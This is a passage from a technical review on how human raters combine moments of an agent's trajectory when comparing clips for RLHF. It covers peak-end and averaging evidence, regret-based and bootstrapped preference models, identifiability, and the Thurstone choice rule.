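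In a hospital study published in 1996, Redelmeier and Kahneman had patients report their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but duration had no significant effect on how patients rated them afterwards, either on the day or a month later. Pain at the worst moment and in the final moments predicted the ratings well. The study also included patients having stones broken up by lithotripsy. Armitage (2025) describes it in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* and counts the last three minutes as the end.

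These hospital data show which moments were associated with bad memories, but the doctors had not varied the endings. A randomised trial in 2003 varied them by having the doctor, in one group, leave the tip of the instrument still for a short time before removing it, which added a period of milder discomfort. Patients did not know which version they had received. According to Armitage, those in this group found the final moments less painful, rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant and were more likely to return for a repeat examination. This is good evidence that a gentler ending causes a better memory, and that the effect is large enough to change behaviour.

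*Mental effort and discomfort* (Hsu, Propp and colleagues, 2018), a bigger study, directly tested how people judge a total. It gave 401 people a tiring exercise in which digits appeared one after another and they had to keep adding the last two. Each person did a randomly chosen number of blocks, from five to nine, each lasting about a minute. After each block, participants rated their current discomfort from 1 to 7. A few minutes after finishing, they rated their *total* discomfort on the same scale.

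Although the question included the word "total", people did not report anything like a total. Their answers had a correlation of −0.03 with the length of the task. Peak and end discomfort together accounted for 73% of the variance in the answers, with the peak weighted more than twice as heavily as the end. Adding the actual total to the statistical model raised this by half a percentage point, which was not significant. Adding the average raised it by 3.8 points, and adding the first rating raised it by 2 points. The average was the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.86, against 0.84 for the peak, 0.76 for the end and 0.72 for the total. In this task the total is roughly the average multiplied by the number of blocks, and the multiplication made the prediction worse.

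Remembered discomfort was also a poor predictor of whether people were willing to do the task again. The peak and end together explained only 5% of the variance in willingness, nearly all of it due to the end. How well people thought they had performed mattered more. So how people judge an episode and whether they choose to have more of it can depend on different things.

### How well a plain average does

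Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, pooled the research on the peak-end rule in a meta-analysis. The peak-end effect was large and held up across the conditions they examined. It was stronger than the effects of the beginning, the least intense moment and duration. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, report that the meta-analysis found a peak-end correlation of 0.581 across 174 effect sizes (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661) and essentially no effect of duration. They add that the overall average had an effect similar in size to the peak-end effect.

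When the two clips in an RLHF comparison have the same number of steps, each clip's average is its sum divided by the same constant. A person who averages the steps and a person who adds them would pick the same winner, apart from random error. So evidence that people average the steps is partly evidence for the additive model, as long as the clips are equally long.

Some of the best evidence for the average comes from ordinary life. Miron-Shatz (2009) asked people in three national samples to reconstruct a day episode by episode and to rate the day as a whole. As Li and colleagues summarise the results, the average feeling over the day, weighted by the length of each episode, predicted the rating best. Endings hardly mattered, which is unsurprising because most days end with going to bed. Peaks contributed mainly when people were making comparative judgements, which RLHF always asks for.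 Days are all about equally long, so this study can't distinguish an average from a total. Holidays vary in length, so they can separate the two. For holidays of 2 to 16 days, the average over 24-hour periods again predicted recalled happiness best.

Rode and colleagues found that people neglected the duration of a meal and preferred meals that got better, but found little sign that the peak or the end played a special role.

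Schäfer, Zimmermann and Sedlmeier (2014), in *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*, compared all three formulas on the same data. Fifty-four students listened to complete songs, three to eight minutes long, and moved a slider to show how intense their emotions were. Later they heard a short excerpt of each song as a reminder and rated the song's overall intensity. These ratings correlated at 0.81 with the average, 0.78 with the peak-end score and 0.74 with the sum. In a statistical model that combined the average and the peak-end score, both helped predict the ratings, but the average had more than twice the weight (0.59 against 0.26).

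The differences between these correlations are small because the formulas are closely related. In the music data, the average and the peak-end score had a correlation of 0.90. Cojuharenco and Ryvkin (2008) examined why this happens and found that neither formula predicted people's overall evaluations better than the other. *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* (Lim, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) summarises the two reasons they gave for the correlation. First, people differ in how strongly they respond, so an enthusiastic listener will tend to have a higher peak, ending and average than an unenthusiastic one. Second, feelings persist from one moment to the next, so the last moment resembles the ones before it. The peak-end rule may therefore fit such data well only because the peak and the end are a decent sample of the whole.

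Separating the formulas requires episodes for which they give different results. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, showed 40 students a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes that was cheerful at first and then turned nasty. The viewer plays an android that two scientists have just brought to consciousness. One scientist kills the other and finally shuts the android down. Afterwards the students retold the story, rated how positive or negative they had felt during each part, and rated the film as a whole.

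The ending did not significantly predict how positively the students rated the film overall, even though this was a case where endings should have mattered most. Immediately after the film, the best predictor was the most positive moment, or peak, which accounted for 42% of the variance, against 29% for the average. When the students returned about a week later, the average predicted best, at 46%, and the peak had fallen to 24%. These figures are rough because the sample is small and the students rated the parts of the film from memory. But an earlier study of holidays also found that the peak mattered less over time, with peaks and ends predicting people's evaluations after three weeks but not after seven. RLHF collects its comparisons within seconds, when the peak has the most influence.

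*The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* (Xie and Li, 2026) reports contrary evidence from 32 students who learned four or eight words with a phone app. The students' overall ratings correlated at 0.76 with the peak-end score but only 0.31 with the average of their ratings for the app's pages. The researchers again collected the page ratings afterwards, by replaying a recording of the screen. In a second experiment with 56 students, brighter colours and cartoon graphics on either the completion page or the final page raised the overall rating, which at least shows that improving one or two moments can raise the judgement of the whole. Changing both pages raised the rating by less than the sum of the separate effects.

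It seems most likely that people form something like an average and give extra weight to extreme moments and, in some settings, to the end. A simple way to write this is

$$F=(1-\lambda)\,\bar r+\lambda\,F_{\text{PE}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average step score and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the weight that goes to the peak-end score. Clip A scores 3 whatever the value of $\lambda$, and clip B scores $2.5+2.5\lambda$. The preference therefore switches from A to B as soon as $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2. In the music study the peak-end score's share of the two coefficients was about 0.3. Those coefficients are standardised, so they don't translate directly into $\lambda$, but a modest amount of extra weight on two moments could clearly be enough to reverse a close comparison.

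The extended version of clip A scores $2.6-0.6\lambda$, which is below 3 for every possible $\lambda$. So even if people used a plain average instead of the peak-end rule, they would still disagree with the sum about an extra step worth 1. The average and the sum rank clips the same way when all clips are equally long. Their disagreement matters when an agent can decide when to stop, because a summed reward favours taking the extra step. Unlike the average, the sum also predicts more confident choices between longer clips. With a logistic curve applied to the averages, A has a 62% chance of being preferred to B, even if both clips run for twice as long.

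### Sequences that get better

Neither the sum nor the average of a sequence depends on order, so a preference for one order over another is evidence against both. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) argued that people usually prefer sequences of outcomes that improve over time. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) lists related findings. People prefer rising payments to falling ones, even when the rising payments total less. They also prefer fading discomfort to growing discomfort, and report more satisfaction and a better mood when things are improving.

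A clip with step scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 has the same sum (10) and average (2.5) as a clip with those scores in reverse. A discount factor below 1 would give the falling clip the higher value because its best steps come first, so discounting moves the prediction in the wrong direction. The peak-end rule gives the rising clip 4 and the falling clip 2.5. But a good ending may not be the whole explanation, because the cold-water paper cites evidence that the speed at which an episode improves or deteriorates also affects how people evaluate it.

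Gershman offers an explanation based on *prediction errors*, the differences between the reward someone receives and the reward they expected. On the way to a goal, a positive prediction error means things are going better than expected, and its size roughly follows how fast the expected future reward is rising. If people value positive surprises for their own sake, they will like sequences that keep improving.

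An additive reward function can still represent a preference for improvement if it scores the change from one state to the next, as the lunar lander's does. If 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe how well balanced a robot looks, the changes in balance add up to +3 for the rising clip and −3 for the falling clip. A preference for a memorable peak can't be represented this way, because whether a step is the peak depends on every other step in the clip.

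### Values seen in quick succession

Experiments that show people a rapid series of items and ask for one overall judgement are closer to watching a two-second clip of a robot than studies of an hour in hospital are. Lim and colleagues first had 66 heterosexual men rate 500 pictures of women for attractiveness, on two separate days. They then showed each man series of four or seven of these pictures, for 1.3 seconds each, and asked how satisfied he was with the series as a whole. They used the ratings of the single pictures as the step scores. This is a stronger design than asking people to reconstruct their feelings afterwards, because the step scores come from a separate session.

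For the series of four, the average, which weights all four equally, predicted the overall ratings best. The peak-end score came second, followed by the peak alone and then the end alone. Because all the series were equally long, the sum would have done just as well as the average. Of the experiments described here, this is the one in which people watched something most like a short clip.

It was not the whole story, however. Lim and colleagues improved on the average by letting the weights vary in a general formula,

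$$y=\sum_i w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the rating of picture $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Equal weights give the average. Letting $w_i$ depend on a picture's position allows for *recency*, the tendency to give more weight to what came last. Letting it depend on how much the man liked the picture allows the very attractive or unattractive ones to count for more. The combined model predicted the ratings better than the average did.

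The limits of memory mattered more in longer series. In another task, each man watched 100 pictures and stopped after every 8 to 13 of them to rate everything he had seen so far. Models fitted the data better when they considered only a window of recent pictures. But a fixed window left out striking earlier pictures, so Lim and colleagues also tried models in which a picture's influence fades at a rate that depends on how much the viewer liked it. Combining the two approaches worked best. The rate of fading was also related to how well each man remembered the pictures in a separate test. In a long enough series, people seem to shift from weighting all moments equally towards giving more weight to recent and memorable ones, and memory appears to be a good part of the reason.

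Earlier experiments with other materials also suggest that memory demands matter. Lim and colleagues report that Langer and colleagues found a peak-end bias in one setting, but not when people viewed the series without distraction. Liersch and McKenzie found the bias when they presented a series as numbers but not when they presented it as a graph. A graph shows the whole series at once, so nobody has to remember it. Neither study found the bias when the task was easy, which suggests that people would not show it when judging a one-second clip of a single movement.

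### From felt experience to judged behaviour

In most of these experiments, people rated their own pleasure, pain or effort, whereas an RLHF rater judges what a robot did and may feel little while watching. None of the experiments fitted peak-end or recency weights to people's choices between clips of an agent, so applying such weights to RLHF is an extrapolation.

People don't have to feel pain themselves to neglect its duration. In Varey and Kahneman's study, people judged somebody else's discomfort from a list of numbers, and the peak and end explained almost all of their judgements. The colonoscopy researchers also asked the doctor and nurse to rate each patient's overall discomfort without seeing the patient's own ratings. Their judgements also depended mainly on the worst and final moments, and had no relation to how long the procedure took. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that, as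 a general principle, people represent extended events by a few selected moments, much as the visual system seems to describe objects by their edges.

These observers were estimating how someone felt, which is different from judging how well someone performed. Hsu and colleagues cite an argument by Zauberman, Diehl and Ariely that people who evaluate an experience for information rely more on its beginning, whereas people who evaluate its pleasantness rely more on its ending and on how it changed. If this is right, a person who compares two robots to find out which is more competent could give extra weight to the first moments of each clip, the opposite of what the peak-end rule predicts. Finn and Miele also found, in experiments with maths tests, that an easy beginning made a test as attractive as an easy ending did.

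Li and colleagues come closer to studying judged competence. They surveyed 324 patients at a Chinese hospital, who rated different parts of a consultation and their trust in the doctor. Trust had a correlation of 0.86 with the rating of the end of the visit, 0.84 with the rating of the process and 0.83 with the rating of the peak. Patients gave all these ratings in one questionnaire, so someone who liked the doctor probably gave high marks throughout. The small differences between the correlations therefore don't establish whether patients gave the ending extra weight or hardly any.

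Tasks with a goal raise another problem for the peak-end rule. Kahneman and colleagues note that when a hopeful episode ends in disappointment, people may discount the earlier pleasure and count only the end. Similarly, if a robot rises well into a backflip but lands on its head, the peak-end rule would still give it credit for the rise (if the rise is the peak), while a person who cares about landing would give it none.

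A clip also may not have an end in the relevant sense. In an experiment by Fredrickson, pairs of strangers talked for several hours. Feelings during the final conversation closely matched evaluations of the whole relationship among those who thought they would not meet again, but not among those who expected to continue another day. When a program cuts a clip from the middle of a run, the viewer can see that the robot is still moving at the last frame. If the clip plays on a loop, the last frame leads straight back to the first.

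Applying the peak-end rule also depends on how long a moment lasts. Christiano and colleagues' clips contained 15 to 60 steps in a second or two, and nobody forms a separate opinion of each one. In the psychological studies a "moment" is usually much longer. Schäfer and colleagues defined the end of a song as its last ten seconds, the mental-arithmetic study used blocks of about a minute, and the hospital researchers used three minutes. By any of these definitions a two-second clip is shorter than a single moment, so the peak-end rule doesn't predict how a person combines its steps. Applying the rule to single steps, as in the table for clips A and B, assumes that a viewer would notice each step as an event. That is reasonable for a move on a board or a message in a conversation, but not for a thirtieth of a second of leg movement.

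The evidence against adding therefore applies most to long episodes with distinct events, where people can forget some of what happened. The forty-step task at the end of the previous section is one such episode. If each of the thirty-nine good steps is worth 1 and deleting the wrong folder is worth −20, the sum is 19 and the average is a little under 0.5, so the run is a success by either measure. The peak-end score is −20, since the worst moment is also the last. Most people would probably agree with the peak-end score, but they could do so without a faulty memory, because the folder is still gone when the run is over.

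## Judging what the clip does not show: future outcomes and better alternatives

The deleted folder matters because somebody needs it after the run. The other half of Bewley and Lecue's objection to the additive formula also concerns what the clip does not show, namely what an agent seems about to do or nearly did. A car speeding towards a wall has not hit anything yet, and a driver who runs a red light without an accident has done no damage. If the step scores record only what has happened so far, both drivers look fine whether one adds the scores, averages them or uses only the peak and the end.

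A passenger dislikes driving fast near walls only because she fears a crash. A reward function could give such driving low scores, but a program that learns those scores has learned her forecast of a crash instead of her goal of avoiding one.

Research on how people judge decisions and causes supports the objection. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published experiments on *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Participants read about choices made under uncertainty, such as a doctor's decision to operate, and rated the thinking behind them. They gave higher ratings when the outcome was good, even though the person deciding had known the same things in either case. When asked, participants said outcomes should not count. In gambles for money, ratings also rose when the option the gambler had turned down came out badly.

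Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues have studied judgements of cause with short animations of colliding billiard balls. Ball A hits ball B, which rolls through a gate, and participants say how far A caused B to go through. Their answers depend on how likely they think it is that B would have missed the gate without the collision. Eye tracking shows that people look along the path B would have taken, which suggests they simulate the alternative as they watch.

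These participants were judging other people's decisions or the motion of objects, which is closer to what an RLHF rater does than rating one's own pain. Some tentative evidence also comes from RLHF itself. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to ignore anything they had not witnessed, but Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, interpret the results as showing that the learned reward functions reflected rewards the raters anticipated.

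### Scoring where a clip begins and ends

Write $V^*(s)$ for the value of state $s$ when the agent acts as well as possible from there.

The simplest way to include the future is to add the value of the clip's final state to its partial return. Marklund and Van Roy call the result the *bootstrapped return*. For a clip of $T$ steps it is

$$B(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

Here $V$ is the viewer's estimate of the reward still to come, which may be wrong. Knox and colleagues also tried a version that uses the correct value $V^*$.

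The bootstrapped return gives an agent credit for starting in a good position. Subtracting the value of the first state removes this credit and leaves the *change in expected return*:

$$\Delta(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_T)-V^*(s_0)$$

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with two clips of a car near a brick wall. Suppose a crash gives a reward of −100, a scrape gives −5 and everything else gives 0. In one clip, the car starts safe and ends a moment before a crash it can no longer avoid. Its partial return is 0, but its final state has a value of −100. In the other clip, the car starts on course for the wall but only scrapes it. Its partial return is −5 and its final state has a value of 0. Its first state had a value of −5, because a scrape was the best result still available.

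Partial return with a logistic choice rule predicts that 99% of viewers would pick the car that is about to crash. The scraped car scores far higher on both bootstrapped return (−5 versus −100) and change in expected return (0 versus −100).

The future does not affect the comparison in one special case. If two clips start in the same state and run until the task ends, their first states have equal values and no reward remains to be earned after their last states. If chance also plays no part, all these scores rank the clips in the same order as partial return. Two complete replies to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there.

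### When chance intervenes

An action can be wise and turn out badly, or foolish and turn out well. To separate the quality of an action from its result, let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the reward that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. Knox and colleagues define the *regret* of a clip as

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

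Each term is the expected reward that an action gave up compared with the best action in that state, whatever happened next. A clip in which every action is optimal has zero regret. The preference model applies the usual logistic function to the difference in regret between two clips, so it predicts that viewers will tend to choose the clip with less regret.

If transitions are deterministic, then $Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})$. The values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel in the sum, so regret is the negative of the change in expected return.

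They can disagree when results are uncertain. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying 100, so buying it loses 0.9 on average. Suppose running a red light saves time worth 0.2 but carries a 1% chance of a crash, which is a loss of 100. The table gives the scores for clips in which the ticket wins and the driver does not crash, calculated with the correct state values.

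| Clip | Partial return | Bootstrapped return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car about to hit the wall | 0 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys a ticket and wins | 99 | 99 | 99 | 0.9 |
| Buys no ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs a red light unharmed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Stops at the light | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of these scores, only regret reflects what nearly happened, so only regret counts against the driver who ran the light. But regret ignores luck altogether. Someone who judged by regret would think less of the lottery winner than of the person who bought no ticket, and because of outcome bias, many people probably would not. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the comparison is presented. They note that the formula without the correction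 for chance looks more suitable for people who judge by outcomes.

### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested regret against partial return with a simple delivery game. A van moves one cell at a time around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 50 and hitting a sheep gives −50, and either one ends the episode. Every other move gives −1 on ordinary road or −2 on brick, with a further −1 for a roadblock or +1 for a coin. The game is deterministic, so the experiment cannot distinguish regret from the change in expected return.

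The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They first learned the rules, with the rewards expressed in dollars, and practised driving the van to earn as much as possible. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips, with the option to answer that the clips were equally good or that they couldn't tell, and then took a test on the rules. Of 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 for low test scores and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences. The second exclusion probably doesn't favour regret, because partial return also predicts that people will avoid sheep.

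To test whether state values affected people's choices separately from partial return, the researchers grouped pairs of clips by the difference in their partial returns. In the two groups with enough data, where the difference was 1 or 2, people tended to choose the clip in which the van's position had improved more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. People who judged by partial return alone would not have shown this tendency.

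The researchers then gave each model the true reward function, fitted only the overall scale of the rewards, and measured how well it predicted people's answers. The average cross-entropy loss on held-out answers was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. This means that partial return gave a probability of about 54% to the answer a person chose and regret gave about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. Regret predicted the answers better, but neither model predicted them well. Some of the error is unavoidable, because no model of this kind can get below 0.69 on a pair that someone called equal. The researchers also chose to include many pairs on which the models disagree, so the gap between the models' losses would probably be smaller for clips chosen at random.

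A more flexible model did better still, with a loss of 0.55. It gave separate weights to the value of the first state, the partial return and the value of the last state. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the weight on the last state was 0.94 and the weight on the first state was −0.53. Regret would require weights of 1 and −1. People apparently gave the van's final position almost as much weight as regret implies, but gave its starting position only about half the weight regret implies.

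For example, one van starts three cells from the destination and drives away, back and away again. Another starts ten cells away and drives three cells straight towards it. On ordinary road each van has a partial return of −3, but the first has a regret of 4 and the second a regret of 0. The first van is still closer to its 50 dollars, so its bootstrapped return is higher, at 44 against 41. With the fitted weights, the second van scores about 0.9 higher than the first, which is between its lead of 4 under regret and its deficit of 3 under bootstrapped return.

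Recovering an unknown reward function is harder with regret than with partial return, because $V^*$ and $Q^*$ depend on the very rewards that the program is trying to find. In principle the program would have to solve the whole game again whenever it adjusted a reward. Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing a set of policies from 70 random reward functions. For each policy $\pi$ and state $s$ they calculated $\psi^{\pi}(s)$, the list of feature totals that the policy can expect to collect from $s$ onward. The value of any policy under candidate weights $w$ is then a quick weighted total, and the best of these totals approximates the value of optimal play:

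$$V^*(s)\approx\max_{\pi}\ w^{\top}\psi^{\pi}(s)$$

They removed every policy that was optimal for the true rewards, so that the set did not already contain the answer. Training with regret was slower, and its loss sometimes jumped after reaching a low level. The game has only six reward features, and preparing a suitable set of policies for a complex robot could be difficult.

The researchers divided the human preferences into batches, learned a reward function from each batch and measured how well an agent trained on it would do in the game. With at least 181 preferences per batch, both models always led to near-optimal policies, though regret usually did slightly better. With about 18 to 90, regret led to near-optimal policies more often, and the difference was statistically significant except at 18. Regret also matched or beat the more flexible model at every batch size, even though the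 more flexible model was the best at predicting people's choices.

Partial return did this well only because the researchers had collected extra data to help it. Their original 1,437 preferences contained no clips in which the episode ended early. On a scale where random moves score 0 and optimal play scores 1, the policy learned from these preferences with partial return scored −12.7, and the one learned with regret scored 0.999. Adding pairs that contained early endings fixed the problem, and removing only those pairs returned the score to −12.7. The failure comes from the limits of what can be inferred about rewards from their sums, even if people judge clips faithfully by those sums.

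There are other reasons not to generalise too quickly from the delivery game. The researchers had to teach people the rewards, because otherwise they could not have calculated any clip's partial return or regret. Someone who has just practised driving a van to a destination for money has good reason to look at where the van is heading. In ordinary RLHF, nobody can teach raters the reward function, because their answers are used to find it. Knox and colleagues say they are confident that training influences how people judge, and later work has deliberately taught people to follow a particular preference model. The human data also come from a single small map and from a third of the people who took part.

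### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

A preference model is *identifiable* if unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips, made by people who follow the model, would be enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, and no other clip ranks above these. The comparisons therefore show which clips rank highest, and so which actions are optimal.

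Preferences based on partial return do not, in general, identify the reward function. Suppose a robot loses 1 for every step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there quickly. If 2 is added to every reward, the robot earns 1 per step and should avoid the goal forever. But the partial return of every three-step clip rises by 6, so the differences between clips, and therefore the comparisons, stay the same. In the delivery game, the basic penalty for each move is a constant of this kind, which explains the score of −12.7. Regret does not have this problem because the added constant changes which actions are optimal, and so changes the ranking of the clips.

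Early endings help partial return because the program can fix the reward at 0 for every step after the end. Two clips then contain different numbers of steps with unknown rewards, so a constant added to those rewards no longer cancels. This assumes that people also see the time after the end as worth nothing, which may be false if finishing early frees the robot for other useful work. Another solution is to make all episodes equally long, as Christiano and colleagues and Bewley and Lecue did, so that a constant changes every episode's return by the same amount and does not affect the best policy.

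When clips are equally long, the bootstrapped return has the same weakness as partial return, because the program fits $V$ as a separate function that does not have to agree with $r$. Marklund and Van Roy avoid this problem by considering only futures that never end, where adding a constant to the reward does not change which future is better.

Gambles cause a different problem. Suppose an agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or take an even bet between winning some amount and losing 10, after which the game is over. If the win is 11, the bet is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the win is 9, the bet is worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. In both cases, people who always chose the higher partial return would prefer a winning bet to playing safe and playing safe to a losing bet, so their answers would not show whether the agent should bet.

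If people judged by regret, it would be easy to tell from their choices. With a win of 11, they would prefer any clip in which the agent bets, whether it wins or loses, to one in which it plays safe. With a win of 9, they would prefer the safe clip to either betting clip.

This argument against partial return assumes that people never make errors. If their choices follow the logistic curve, how often they err depends on the size of the win, but the errors are too rare to be of practical use. People would choose the safe option over the winning bet about 2 times in 100,000 if the win is 11, and about 12 times in 100,000 if it is 9. Knox and colleagues also object to relying on errors to have exactly the right form. In their simulations, some cells of a grid gave a reward of 1,000 or −50 with equal probability. Given 3,000 noisy comparisons per map, partial return led to a near-optimal policy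 on none of ten maps, while regret did so on all ten.

Longer clips can reduce the problem. Marklund and Van Roy argue that a long trajectory can replace a gamble, because the frequencies of events within it serve as probabilities. If the agent could bet repeatedly, one could show people a clip with one win and one loss. Its partial return would be 1 if wins paid 11 and −1 if they paid 9, so comparing it with two safe choices would show whether betting was better than choosing the safe option.

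The gamble also shows how hard it is for people to judge by regret. When the win is 11, someone judging by regret would rather see the agent bet and lose 10 than play safe and lose nothing. Baron and Hershey's participants found it hard to set outcomes aside even when they thought they should. Identifiability is a reason to want people to judge by regret, but it doesn't show that they do.

Regret's advantage in learning also appears with limited data. Knox and colleagues generated 100 random delivery maps and had each model learn from simulated people whose preferences matched that model exactly. With 30 comparisons, regret led to near-optimal policies on 83 maps and partial return on 73. With 3,000, regret did so on 96 and partial return on 91. These clips had three steps, and the difference largely disappeared when the researchers lengthened them to 20.

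### Forecasts that may be wrong

To judge by regret, a viewer has to know how good the best available actions would have been. Knox and colleagues designed the delivery game so that bad moves are easy to spot but the best move is hard to work out from most cells, and regret still predicted people's preferences better than partial return did. This is some evidence that the regret model can work even when viewers judge imperfectly. But a van on a grid is much easier to judge than a chess position, and people often want an agent's help because they don't know what to do.

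Marklund and Van Roy show how a viewer's mistake can mislead a program that assumes her preferences reflect regret. A viewer wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. In one clip the robot goes to the left edge of a grid, which is a dead end, and in another it makes progress towards the treasure. She prefers the first clip because she wrongly believes that the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. A program that uses the correct map, and assumes that she does too, will infer a large reward on the left.

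With the bootstrapped return, the program fits one function for what she wants, $r$, and another for what she expects, $V$. It can then account for her mistake with a high $V$ at the left edge and still learn the correct $r$. Similarly, someone who watches chess may like clips in which the opponent loses a queen, although she only wants to win. The capture belongs in $V$, because she values it only as a sign that a win is likely.

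Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences between complete futures and gambles over them. The second is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it, and that she imagines these futures using fixed, though possibly mistaken, beliefs about how the world works and how the agent will act. In her imagined world, any clip's influence on the frequency of later events must eventually wear off. Under these axioms, some pair of functions $r$ and $V$ reproduces all her preferences between clips, and in any such pair $r$ ranks complete futures as she does.

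This flexibility requires a lot of data. In a simulation, two artificial viewers wanted a robot to go to the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid, and one of them believed that the grid wrapped around at its edges. The program recovered the same reward function from either viewer, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of the rewards. It learned the reward for each cell separately, so a program that could generalise from one cell to another would presumably need fewer. Learning was even slower when the viewer's estimates of the future, $V$, were large relative to the rewards. Choosing clips that end in the same state helps because $V$ then cancels, though this also removes the viewer's forecast from the comparison.

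Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, propose a forecast that viewers may find easier to make. SP3O is an algorithm that trains a policy directly on comparisons of clips, without learning a reward function first. Its preference model scores a clip of $L$ steps as

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1}r(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s_L,a_L)$$

Here $\hat Q$ is the viewer's estimate of the reward the agent will collect from the last step onward if it keeps behaving as it does now. Assmus and colleagues place this model between partial return and regret. It includes future reward, but the viewer only has to know how this agent behaves, which she can learn by watching it, and not the best possible way to act.

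The choice of forecast can change how a clip is judged. Suppose a car is speeding towards a wall but still has room to brake, and the agent driving it never brakes. A perfect driver could still stop in time, so $V^*$ has not fallen and the clip's regret is zero. A viewer who has watched this agent before expects a crash, and the SP3O score includes the expected penalty. That score seems closer to what Bewley and Lecue meant when they wrote about what an agent is about to do.

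Assmus and colleagues calculate how much a wrong forecast can matter. If the viewer's forecast is off by at most $\nu$, it adds an error of at most $\gamma^{L-1}\nu$ to the program's estimate of how good the policy is, where $L$ is the number of steps in a clip and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is 96% of $\nu$ for 5-step clips and 61% for 50-step clips. But a viewer gets through fewer long clips in the same time, which increases the random error. The best length balances the two errors, and in their simulations it grew with the amount of behaviour the viewer could watch.

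Programs made all the judgments in these experiments. For the simulated robots, a program calculated the preferences from the true rewards and took $\hat Q$ from what actually happened in the rest of the run, so its preferences were based on better information about the future than any human would have. In a language-model experiment, an automatic classifier compared the toxicity of sentences without forecasting anything. It is still unknown whether real viewers predict an agent's future from its current habits or from what a competent agent would do.

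### Regret is still a sum

The regret model still assumes that the viewer adds up a score for each step, but the score is regret instead of reward. The additive decomposition holds because the regret of a step depends only on the state and action at that step. A program that assumes partial return could therefore wrongly treat the negated step regrets as rewards. Contrastive preference learning, a later method, uses the same additive structure to train a policy without learning a reward function.

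The evidence about remembered episodes therefore counts against regret as much as against partial return. Ten moves that each lose 1 have the same total regret as a single blunder that loses 10. Someone whose judgement depended heavily on the worst moment would judge the blunder much more harshly.

Unlike ordinary rewards, regret cannot fall below zero, and every faultless clip has a regret of exactly zero. A driver who avoids a near-certain crash with a brilliant manoeuvre therefore has the same regret as one who drives faultlessly along an empty road. The model predicts that viewers will choose between the two clips at random, which would be surprising.

 

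The end of a clip can matter to a viewer because it is fresh in her memory or because it shows where the agent is heading, and these reasons are easy to confuse. The delivery game partly separates them, because on ordinary road a move towards the destination earns the same reward as a move away from it. Extra weight on the last reward therefore cannot explain why people cared about the van's direction. But the clips were only three moves long, so viewers had almost nothing to forget, and we cannot tell from these data how people would combine good and bad decisions over two hundred steps.

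## From fitness to a choice: the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry rules

A model of how people form an overall opinion of a clip, whether by adding, averaging or looking ahead, also needs a choice rule, because a person who sees the same pair of clips twice doesn't always give the same answer. The examples so far have used the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry rule without explaining where it comes from. Bewley and Lecue preferred an older alternative, the Thurstone rule.

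### Noisy impressions

Psychophysics is the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. In a typical experiment, a person lifts two weights and says which is heavier. She makes many mistakes when the weights are nearly equal, and fewer as the difference in weight grows. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a "law of comparative judgment" to explain this pattern. He also applied it to qualities that have no physical scale, such as the seriousness of crimes.

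Thurstone supposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time a person considers it. Let the impression of clip $i$ vary according to a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $C_{ii}$, and let the covariance $C_{ij}$ measure how far the impressions of clips $i$ and $j$ rise and fall together. The person picks whichever clip makes the stronger impression at that moment. The difference between two such impressions also has a normal distribution, with mean $\mu_i-\mu_j$ and variance $C_{ii}+C_{jj}-2C_{ij}$. The probability that this difference is above zero is

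$$P(i \succ j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{C_{ii}+C_{jj}-2C_{ij}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

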